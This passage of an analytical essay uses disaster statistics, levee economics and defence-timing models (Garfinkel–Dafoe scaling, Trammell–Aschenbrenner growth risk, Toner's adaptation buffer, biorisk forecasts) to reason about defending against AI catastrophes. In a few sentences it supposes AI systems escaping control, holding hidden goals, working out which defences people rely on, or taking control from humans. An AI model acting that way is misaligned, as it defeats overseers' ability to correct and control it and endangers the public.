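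Between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016, the mortality rate fell about 6.5-fold and the loss rate nearly fivefold. Both rates fell whichever circle was used, and fell fastest in the early years. Total damage still rose by about $2.6 billion a year, partly because there was much more property to damage.

In the formula for the invented drug, the mortality rate is S/N, or f × (1 − c × e). It can fall because defences improve or because the hazards are weaker, and Formetta and Feyen didn't measure the strength of each storm or flood. It can also fall because officials report more small disasters. Suppose records from the 1980s contain three storms, which killed 10, 20 and 30 of every 10,000 people exposed. Thirty years later, three similar storms strike, but officials also record four small ones that each killed 1 in 10,000. The median drops from 20 to 1, although nobody is safer. The number of recorded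 events rose by about 17 a year, so better reporting may explain part of the 6.5-fold fall.

### The gap between rich and poor places

Mortality rates fell faster in poorer countries than in richer ones. In the 1980s the rate in poorer countries was more than ten times that in richer countries, and by 2007–2016 it was 4.4 times as high. In the later period, the ratio ranged from 1.5 for general floods to about nine for coastal floods and wind.

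*Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026) confirms the general decline but finds less improvement in the poorest places. It used a different database, with 7,061 disasters between 1990 and 2020, and compared regions within countries using an index of health, education and income. The median death rate among exposed people fell by 69.8% worldwide, but in the least developed regions only the rate for floods clearly fell. A person exposed to a storm there was still 8.2 times as likely to die as someone exposed to one in the most developed regions, though the estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 23).

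The two results differ partly because the studies define their groups differently. Formetta and Feyen kept each country in its present-day income group throughout. Teber and colleagues let regions change groups as they developed, and the least developed group shrank from over 75% of the world's exposed population in 1990 to 14% in 2020. Regions that became safer as they developed, many of them in India and China, left the group. The death rate among the regions that remained could therefore stay flat even if most of the people who were in the group in 1990 became much safer.

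Heatwaves are an exception to the pattern, with a recorded risk of death about nine times higher in the most developed regions than in the least developed. The older populations of developed regions may explain some of the difference, and poor countries may not count most of their heat deaths.

*The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* instead measures the share of people affected by a flood or storm who died, which did not change significantly after 1990 in any part of the world. This can be consistent with the other results. If a sea wall halves both the number of people affected and the number who die, deaths per exposed person halve, but the share of affected people who die stays the same. Such protection can't be the whole explanation, because Teber and colleagues found that disasters affected a growing share of exposed people in highly developed regions.

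### Separating the hazard from the defence

Teber and colleagues partly filled the gap left by Formetta and Feyen by matching each disaster to weather data and comparing floods and storms of similar intensity. People in less developed regions still suffered more. Recorded floods and storms also tended to be more intense in developed regions, presumably because weaker ones did too little harm there to enter the database. Comparing only recorded disasters may therefore understate how much safer those regions are.

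In *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) modelled how the impacts of 1,729 European floods between 1950 and 2020 would have differed if one factor at a time had stayed as it was in 1950. Flood deaths fell nearly fivefold between the 1950s and the 2010s, and lower vulnerability did more than any other factor to reduce them. Changes in climate slightly increased deaths over the whole period, so milder weather can't explain the fall. However, a few very deadly floods in the 1950s and 1960s make the fall look steeper.

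Property also became less vulnerable, but exposure grew faster. Economic growth alone would have raised flood damage by 270%, and lower vulnerability reduced it by 63%. If the two effects multiply, damage was 3.7 × 0.37 = 1.37 times what it would have been without either change. These figures probably understate the value of defence, because Paprotny and colleagues studied only floods that happened, not those that better barriers prevented.

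The statistics show less clearly which defences reduce deaths, but early warning may be one of them. According to *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024), death rates from floods and storms fell by 73% between 2000–2009 and 2014–2023 in countries with health warning systems that use climate information, but by only 21% in countries without them. Countries with such systems may also have better hospitals and roads, so the warnings probably do not account for the whole difference.

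Progress in reducing vulnerability may also have slowed. Paprotny and colleagues found the largest reductions before 1990, which fits the flattening in the global figures. Teber and colleagues discuss an analysis of 913 floods that showed little improvement after 2000, and suggest that their own sample of 3,694 floods gives a better picture. But the trend in their sample begins in 1990, so a steep fall in the 1990s could produce it even if vulnerability had hardly changed since.

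### The same place, hit twice

Comparing two disasters in the same place removes many of the differences between countries. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. For each pair, the researchers scored how the hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact had changed, from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase, where "large" usually meant more than about 50%. Impact included financial losses and disruption, as well as deaths for floods.

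People usually learned from the first event. Vulnerability was lower in the second event in 80% of pairs, and management had improved in 71%. The impact fell in only 20 of the 45 pairs, and whether it fell depended heavily on the size of the second event.

| Second event compared with the first | Pairs | Impact fell | No change | Impact rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally or less hazardous | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
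| Somewhat more hazardous | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Much more hazardous | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

In ten of the 18 successes in the top row, the second event was weaker, so defenders' work doesn't explain the whole drop in impact. The other eight are better evidence that defence helps, because the impact was lower even though the hazard was about the same. Vulnerability had fallen in all eight, but exposure had also fallen in five of them.

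Kreibich and colleagues call the seven much more hazardous events "unprecedented", meaning that local people had probably never experienced anything like them. One was a cloudburst in Malmö, Sweden, in 2014. Rain that heavy falls there about once in 135 years, compared with once in 24 years for the rain in the earlier flood. The cloudburst overwhelmed the sewers and caused €66 million in damage, up from €6 million in the earlier flood. Another was the Cape Town drought of 2015–2018. The city had added a dam and planned water restrictions since its previous drought, but the new one lasted twice as long and left almost no water in reserve.

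Kreibich and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. People tend to prepare for what they have already lived through, and engineers build a levee (an embankment that keeps a river off low land) or a reservoir to handle events only up to a certain size. Raising a levee from four metres to five prevents all the damage from a flood of 4.5 metres, but may do almost nothing against one of six. Unlike the drug in the invented example, which prevented the same share of deaths in every outbreak, a levee has an e close to 1 up to its design limit and can have one close to zero above it. An assessor therefore cannot take the value from ordinary floods and apply it to an extreme one.

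Two places lost less in a second flood than in the first, although the second was somewhat larger. Barcelona lost €33.6 million in 1995 and €3.5 million in 2018. By 2018 it had spent about €136 million on structures such as sewers and had improved its warnings. Along the Danube in Germany and Austria, damage fell from €4 billion in 2002 to €2.32 billion in 2013, although the river's peak flow was almost a third higher at one gauge. Governments there had invested around €3.6 billion between the floods. In both places the investment exceeded the fall in damage, but without it the second flood would presumably have cost more than the first, and the same defences should help in later floods.

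Seven unprecedented events is a small sample, and a higher impact doesn't prove that preparation was useless. If a second flood would have done five times the damage of the first, and better defences limited the damage to three times, the table would still show a rise. The pairs are good evidence that improvements designed around past events often fail to keep up with a much larger one, but they don't measure how much worse the losses would have been without those improvements.

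They also bear on how much of the severity comes from the defender. For floods, changes in impact correlated about equally with changes in hazard (0.64) and changes in vulnerability (0.60). For droughts, the correlation with vulnerability was not significant, perhaps because a measure such as irrigation helps farmers but leaves less drinking water. Teber and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that vulnerability matters more than the intensity of the hazard. They compared some of the world's poorest regions with some of its richest, and vulnerability differs far more between those regions than it changes in one city over 16 years. As with the earthquakes in two towns, how much vulnerability appears to matter depends on the range of cases compared.

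### The levee effect

Protection can also attract people to dangerous places. Once a levee stops the frequent small floods, the land behind it looks safe and people build there, so a flood that overtops or breaks the levee destroys more. Researchers call this the levee effect. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) measured the increase in building in the United States. New levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees, an effect that faded but lasted for decades.

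In an invented example, a levee stops moderate floods but not large ones. A moderate flood would do $20,000 of damage to each home without the levee, and a large flood does $100,000 with or without it.

| | Homes | Damage in a moderate flood (5% chance a year) | Damage in a large flood (0.5% chance a year) | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | $20 million | $100 million | $1.5 million |
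| Levee, no new homes | 1,000 | None | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Levee, 500 new homes | 1,500 | None | $150 million | $0.75 million |

Even with the new homes, the levee halves expected damage. But severity, the average cost of a flood that does any damage, has risen from about $27 million to $150 million, mostly because only the large floods still get past the levee. The number of homes would have to triple before the levee stopped reducing expected damage.

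Real levees can also make flooding worse for some people. A study of the Sny levees on the Mississippi, described by UC Davis, included simulated levee failures. It found that the levees prevent about $51 million of flood damage a year, mainly to farming. But up to a third of the homes behind them face a higher risk than they would without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. The Sny levees also push water elsewhere, adding up to eight feet to floods in Hannibal, Missouri.

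The levee effect is not inevitable. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared land behind thousands of American levees with the surrounding counties. Building generally sped up more behind the levees, but in some counties it slowed, and regulation seems to have gradually reversed the effect. The study measured construction, not flood losses. *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025) studied levees that followed a 1936 US law. House prices rose behind them, but population density went up or down depending on the method of analysis.

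Ouazad and Kahn also simulated the effect of expectations. People who believe the government will protect whatever they build move onto the floodplain, which gives the government good reason to protect them. When the simulated government could not commit in advance to a limited system, three to four times as many people moved there. AI developers could similarly respond to better public defences by releasing more dangerous models, as Bernardi and colleagues feared. The flood data do not show how likely that is, but they are a good reason not to treat exposure as fixed when defences improve.

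### Rare extremes

The long decline in death rates mostly describes typical disasters. Formetta and Feyen used the median rate for each year, type of hazard and income group, and one exceptionally deadly event hardly changes a median. Suppose 99 storms in a decade kill 10 people each and one kills 100,000. If better warnings cut the toll of each smaller storm to two, the median toll falls by 80%, but total deaths fall by less than 1%.

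Real death tolls also vary greatly between events. The European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian heatwave of 2010 together killed about 124,000 people, 15% of all the deaths in Formetta and Feyen's 16,412 events. Total deaths in their data showed no significant downward trend. If their record had begun in 1970, it would have included the Bangladesh cyclone that killed about 300,000 people, equal to more than a third of the 815,293 deaths they counted.

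Extreme events can distort explanations of disaster losses as well as the totals. Paprotny and colleagues estimate that changes to rivers and the land around them raised deaths from European flash floods by 37%. That increase comes largely from one flood in 1962, which killed 815 people. Their model doesn't produce this flood under the conditions of 1950.

People who worry about AI catastrophes mostly worry about extreme ones. The pattern in the paired floods does not always hold, since Bangladesh's later cyclones show that defence can work against very dangerous storms. But a 6.5-fold fall in the typical death rate is weak evidence that the worst event of the next century would be 6.5 times less deadly.

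### Natural and adaptive hazards

Disaster statistics are useful for prediction because natural hazards do not adapt to defences. If a defence has worked against a hundred floods, it will probably work against the next one of similar size.

Disaster statistics are a less reliable guide to how well a defence will work when attackers can respond to it. Suppose a levee is high enough to stop 95% of floods, and past records correctly show this. An enemy who could choose the height of the water would choose one just above the levee, which would then stop none of the attacks. If raising the water that high were so expensive that only 40% of enemies could do it, the levee would stop the other 60%. Flood records can't be used to estimate that 40%, because it depends on what enemies know and can afford. A strong defence can also deter attackers, so the statistics could underestimate its protection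 as well as overestimate it.

Disaster statistics are a reasonable guide to AI accidents that resemble natural disasters. If a faulty AI system accidentally cut the power to a city, backup generators would help about as much as they do after a storm. The statistics are a much poorer guide to the harm from a criminal who uses AI to find the hospitals without generators, or from an AI system that can work out for itself which defences people are relying on.

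## Models of whether defence arrives before the threat

Some researchers model whether a countermeasure will be in use before the threat it counters arrives, because past disasters cannot show how well people will cope with attackers whose tools do not exist yet.

Extending the invented drug example shows why the order matters. Suppose a new laboratory technique lets people create the infection, and from then on there is a 2% chance of a release each year. A release kills 300,000 people before the drug is in use and 43,500 afterwards. If the drug arrives three years after the technique, the expected toll over the technique's first ten years is 24,090. If they arrive together, it is 8,700. Delaying both by three years in the first case would only postpone the 24,090 expected deaths, because reducing the toll requires shortening the gap between the two dates.

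### Differential technology development

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early attempt to influence whether defence arrives before the threat. The Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era, tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make such attacks impractical.

Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The modern term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). The introduction *Differential technological development*, compiled from existing writings, takes its definition from Bostrom's 2019 paper on inventions that could devastate civilisation by default. He wanted to slow technologies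 that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies.

Bostrom rejected the objection, raised in the same introduction, that steering is futile because people will eventually develop any feasible technology. In the example above, both the technique and the drug are always developed, but the expected toll is almost three times as high when the drug comes late.

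Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. Their model is climate policy, which advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others. They distinguish three classes of technology that reduce risk. Fossil fuels and research on viruses can illustrate all three:

| Class | Effect | Fossil fuels | Research on viruses |
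|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | Capturing carbon at a coal plant | Screening orders for DNA |
| Defensive | Limits the harm from outside | Sea walls | Vaccines |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Studying a harmless part of a virus |

Only defensive technologies protect people once a hazard reaches them, so an assessor who credits a country with "protective technology" needs to specify the class of technology.

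Differential technology development requires that someone can foresee or identify what a technology will do, and that someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Governments can regulate and direct research money, while philanthropists and companies can choose what to fund. Speeding up a defence is probably easier than delaying a danger, because one successful programme is enough to bring a drug forward by three years, but a dangerous technique stays delayed only if every laboratory able to develop it holds back.

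The original 2022 version adds that differential technology development can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, as solar power did after more than a century of burning coal. The revised paper calls the approach a "consideration", where the original called it a "principle", and stresses that it does not replace broader oversight of new technology.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin popularised a similar proposal among technologists, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He set it out in November 2023 in an essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up.

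Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, restated the idea as two tests. A technology should improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm, and it should spread power instead of concentrating it in an elite that decides for everyone. His models were democratic Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Asia that long had little government, rather than feudal Europe with its lords and castles. He saw signs of progress in open-source vaccines, growing attention to indoor air quality, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

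The two tests can conflict. A single agency that inspected every DNA order in the world might be the strongest defence against engineered pathogens, but it would also concentrate power. Someone who agrees with Buterin may therefore accept a somewhat weaker defence in exchange for less central control.

Besides defensive technology, Buterin proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a global "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article* (2025). Such a pause could gain time if defences were falling behind.

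### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that helpful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes him and adds that separating them is also difficult because the danger of a technology depends on what already exists. A pathogen may devastate one population and hardly affect another that is immune. Nielsen also suggests that the danger of long-range missiles would depend on whether an effective missile shield came before or after many countries had deployed them.

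Protective technologies can also create dangers. Nielsen argues that brain implants and other ways of raising human intelligence could give people new means of doing harm, though some people hope they would help humanity deal with an AI system that escapes control. He also mentions a deadlier form of mousepox that researchers created by accident while looking for a way to make mice infertile, a project few funders would have classed as dangerous.

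An essay from The Course Correct argues that a defence can work as intended against one enemy and help another. In its invented example, a country builds impenetrable walls to keep out a neighbour's army. A third country has secretly stockpiled biological weapons but has never dared to use them because the infection might spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear by containing the infection. The essay therefore rejects the idea of a single offence-defence balance that innovation can tip towards safety. The example is contrived, but American and Soviet negotiators had a comparable worry about missile defence in 1972.

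The seriousness of these doubts depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a funder speeds up ten technologies and judges seven of them correctly. If each correctly judged technology saves 1,000 lives and each misjudged one causes 5,000 deaths, the programme causes 8,000 more deaths than it prevents. The funder would have to judge at least nine of the ten correctly for the programme to save more lives than it takes.

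Funders can improve their odds of helping defenders more than attackers by choosing countermeasures that are hard to misuse. Air filters and stockpiled masks protect against many germs and are of almost no use to an attacker. The Course Correct essay itself supports "careful defensive steering" as part of a broader response. General tools, such as programs that search for software flaws, are the hardest to classify as defensive or offensive because attackers can use them too.

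### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D, with neither number larger than N. Each side's finds are random and independent of the other's, so the defender has missed any particular flaw with probability 1 − D/N. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

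U = A × (1 − D/N)

With 100 flaws and equally capable sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws that each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 18.75 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 18.75 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, both sides find so few flaws that they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Beyond 50, the defender has already fixed more and more of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A better search tool that both sides can use has the same effect as more investment, so AI could make software less secure for some years and more secure later.

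They find the same pattern in land invasions. When both sides have few troops, an attacker can concentrate on a thinly held stretch of the border, but with enough troops the defender can hold the whole line. They suggest France might have fared better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources, because it could then have extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, to cover the Belgian frontier.

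Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern. An attack fails at any point that the defender fully covers. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Until then, the attacker can exploit the gaps that remain. The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at any one point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe use the formula

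expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If P is 90%, Q is 100% and there is one interceptor per missile, 100 missiles score 10 hits and 1,000 score 100. The defender never reaches a point where extra investment on both sides helps, because interceptors get in each other's way long before they form a wall.

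The software model also depends on programmers not adding flaws faster than defenders remove them, and on attackers and defenders finding flaws independently. The second assumption may be wrong if both sides use the same AI tool. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws, and consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

The number of usable flaws can also be a poor measure of severity. If each side finds 99 of 100 flaws, only one remains unfixed, but the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing about it. If one flaw is enough to shut down a hospital, the defender gains very little until the search is almost complete.

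The model also treats a flaw as fixed once the defender has found it, but the system's owners must still install the fix. If an organisation installs only half of all fixes, the formula becomes U = A × (1 − 0.5 × D/N). The attacker then has 37.5 usable flaws when each side finds 50 flaws, and 50 usable flaws when each side finds 100, so the organisation never reaches the phase that favours defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis to "trailing-edge" organisations, for which slow adoption may be a bigger problem than a lack of knowledge about flaws.

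### Faster growth and total risk

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ask more broadly whether faster technological progress makes it more likely that an existential catastrophe will ever happen. Their model treats every such catastrophe as a total loss, so it covers likelihood but not severity. It is relevant to timing because progress can bring both new dangers and the means to control them.

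Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this equation for the hazard rate:

δ_t = δ̄ × A_t^α × x_t^β

- δ_t is the chance of catastrophe per year at time t.
- A_t is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume.
- x_t is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning risky production.
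- α measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to x_t.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, and their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, if technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level, x falls to one half, and the hazard rate is 2 × (½)² = ½ of what it was. If they consume about 40% more than before, the hazard rate stays the same.

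Faster growth can then lower total risk in two ways. First, the world spends less time in each dangerous state. Suppose technology must pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. If this takes 40 years, the hazard adds up to 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. At double speed it takes 20 years, and the chance falls to 9.5%.

Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling consumption more than halves the value of consuming one more dollar's worth.

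In their simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival from today, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts.

The result also requires every relevant technology and policy to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard rate is A_t/(1 + t)², where A_t is the level of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The second case may be closer to a world in which AI capabilities advance in months while laws, hospitals and vaccine factories take years to put in place.

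The equation above covers what they call state risk, which comes from living with a level of technology. Transition risk comes from the act of developing something new, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that might go wrong. To include it, they multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If the speed doubles, the dangerous stage takes half as long, but its hazard rate rises by a factor of 2^ζ. In the example with an 18% chance of catastrophe at normal speed, the results are:

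| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | Doubled | 0.2 | 18% |
| 2 | Quadrupled | 0.4 | 33% |

Without a policy response, faster progress lowers total risk only if ζ is below 1. If people are already making sacrifices for safety and respond optimally, the limit rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. This result depends on safety measures that can cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring sewage for new germs. It would be weaker for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

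Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, growth can be too fast for safety, but some growth is still safer than none as long as there is any state risk.

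This is a good argument against permanently freezing all technology, since today's nuclear and biological dangers would remain. It is a much weaker argument for racing ahead with AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that advancing vaccines and discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all technology. They accept that slowing down can reduce risk if governments fail badly enough for long enough, and they cite work arguing that current policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies an earlier version of their equation to "an economy with humans still in charge". If AI systems took control, people could no longer use their wealth to make themselves safer.

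### The adaptation buffer

The order of arrival is more predictable for AI misuse, because a few developers usually reach a new capability well before everyone else. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should use the time in between to prepare. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, which starts when someone first demonstrates a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available.

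Toner's argument rests on two opposite trends in cost. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. A terrorist who wants help with a known pathogen needs a fixed level of capability, so an older model that reaches that level is enough.

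The figures for GPT-3 that Bernardi and colleagues cite imply a tenfold fall in cost in about two years. At that rate, a group with $1 million could afford a capability that initially cost $100 million after four years. Controls that made it ten times as expensive for that group would add two years, and each further tenfold increase would add another two. A group that steals a finished model, or downloads an open-weight one, doesn't have to pay for training, so a theft or release can end the buffer immediately.

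Toner is responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who want to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other "rogue actors". They compare AI chips to the uranium needed for nuclear weapons and propose three kinds of control:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers.
- Information security means protecting the parameters of the most capable models from theft.
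- AI security means that developers build in measures to detect and block malicious use.

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society is not ready for them, but she objects to making permanent denial of access the main goal. She compares it to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given level of AI capability would similarly become more intrusive and less effective each year.

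She does support temporary controls, including the existing lag of months or years before open-weight models match private ones. Better forecasts would also help, because people could start preparing before a capability was widespread. She suggests using the time to stockpile protective equipment, build factories that can scale up vaccine production quickly, and help operators of power grids and other infrastructure rework their security. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

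How much protection the buffer provides depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that the share of people or systems they have protected after t months is

c(t) = 1 − exp(−t/6)

so that they reach about 15% of those still unprotected each month. A buffer of four months then protects 49%, and a buffer of twelve months protects 86%. If c is the coverage of the invented drug, an infection released at the end of the buffer kills about 169,000 people in the first case and 67,000 in the second.

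| Length of buffer | Protected if work starts at once | Protected if work starts after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 49% | 15% |
| 12 months | 86% | 78% |
| 24 months | 98% | 97% |

A slow start uses up most of a short buffer but hardly matters when the buffer is long. The formula favours defenders because it assumes they eventually reach everyone, whereas a real programme may never reach old machines that no longer get updates or people without a clinic.

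The same formula helps explain the dispute over controls. If controls extend a twelve-month buffer by two years, coverage rises by about 13 percentage points, from 86% to nearly 100%. If defenders work four times as slowly, which might be realistic for a power grid, 24 replaces 6 in the formula and the same extension raises coverage from 39% to 78%. Hendrycks and colleagues' controls are therefore most valuable where defenders are slow, if they use the extra time. Toner's objection is strongest where people could protect themselves quickly but governments spend their effort on restricting access instead.

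Toner recognises that the buffer could fail if several dangers arrived at once, or if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders no warning period. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of more powerful tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that they could adapt to them.

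### What a delay in development buys

Developers can try to give defences more time by slowing down. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in a December response that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

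The gap between six weeks and three days is plausible because Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work. Its smaller-scale research continued, and its competitors made no matching commitment to stop. Under the coverage formula, adding three days to a four-month buffer protects another 0.8% of people, which would save about 2,300 lives in the drug example. Adding six weeks would protect another 10.5% and save about 28,000 lives.

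Even those gains occur only if the delay also postpones the date when the capability becomes widely available. Suppose Anthropic, which would have been the first to demonstrate a dangerous capability, does so six weeks late while cheaper models arrive on schedule. The buffer between demonstration and wide availability would shrink from four months to about two and a half, and defenders who wait for the demonstration would protect only about 35% of people instead of 49%. If the delay postpones both dates equally, the buffer stays the same, and only defenders who start before the demonstration gain anything.

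Delaying a model's release has a different effect from delaying its training. When a developer has a capability but keeps it private, defenders can study it and prepare while most attackers still lack access. This gives defenders more time, at least until another developer releases a comparable model. Anthropic, for example, paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

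A delay can also give researchers time to make AI systems themselves safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adapts Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction between state and transition risk to model this. With slightly simplified symbols, its hazard rate is

e^(−K) × (h + k × v)

Here h is the hazard per month of staying at the present level of AI capability, k is the hazard of each further step in capability, and v is the number of steps per month. K is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Slower development increases the total hazard from staying at each level, because the world spends longer there. It doesn't directly change the total hazard from the steps, which depends on how many steps developers take, not how quickly they take them.

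The paper sets the growth of K at about 0.086 per month, based on a judgement about risk rather than measurements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a year of safety research cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. It also describes a complete pause, in which the hazard from new steps stops while the hazard from existing systems continues but shrinks as researchers learn more.

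At that rate, six weeks of research would reduce later hazard by about 11%. Suppose the hazard from all future AI development adds up to 0.2, an 18.1% chance of catastrophe, and that existing systems add 0.5% for each month of waiting. A six-week pause by every developer would lower the chance to 16.8%, while a three-day pause would lower it only to 18.0%. If existing systems were more dangerous and added 2% a month, the six-week pause would slightly raise the chance of catastrophe.

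Anthropic's delay may therefore help more against some dangers than others. If the danger comes from faults in its next model, such as weak security or hidden goals, the staff have six more weeks to find and correct them before training begins. If the danger is that someone somewhere uses AI to attack a power grid, the grid's operators gain about three days.

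## Expert forecasts and controlled tests

Timing models show why the pace of defence matters, but many of their inputs are invented or chosen for convenience. Forecasts and experiments can supply better inputs if researchers vary the level of defence while holding the danger constant, but few have done so. Most studies of AI misuse vary the AI's capability and not the level of defence, so they are more informative about the hazard than about severity.

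### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The main exception for biological risk is a forecasting study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked each person for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then asked how the chance would change if AI could do certain things, and if certain safeguards were in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

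| Assumption | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for DNA | 0.4% |

The last two rows show that the safeguards remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI. This is one of the few such estimates in which AI capability stays the same and the protection changes.

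The last row combines two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would keep the parameters of their best models private and stop users from tricking the models into ignoring their restrictions, and major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Screening is a defence in society rather than a change to the AI models, so it would work whatever model an attacker used. The 0.4% is for both kinds together, so it doesn't show how much either contributes. A government would need the separate figures if a capable open-weight model were already in circulation, because only screening would still work.

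Both measures also act before anyone releases a pathogen, so they make an epidemic less likely but don't help people who catch the disease. Vaccines, masks and hospitals could lower the forecast only by keeping an epidemic's deaths below the threshold of 100,000, so the forecast is a poor measure of their benefit. Suppose half of all possible epidemics would kill 150,000 people and the other half 1 million. Vaccines that halved the deaths would bring the smaller epidemics below the threshold, so the forecast should fall by half. If every epidemic would kill 1 million, the same vaccines would save 500,000 lives each time, but the forecast should not change.

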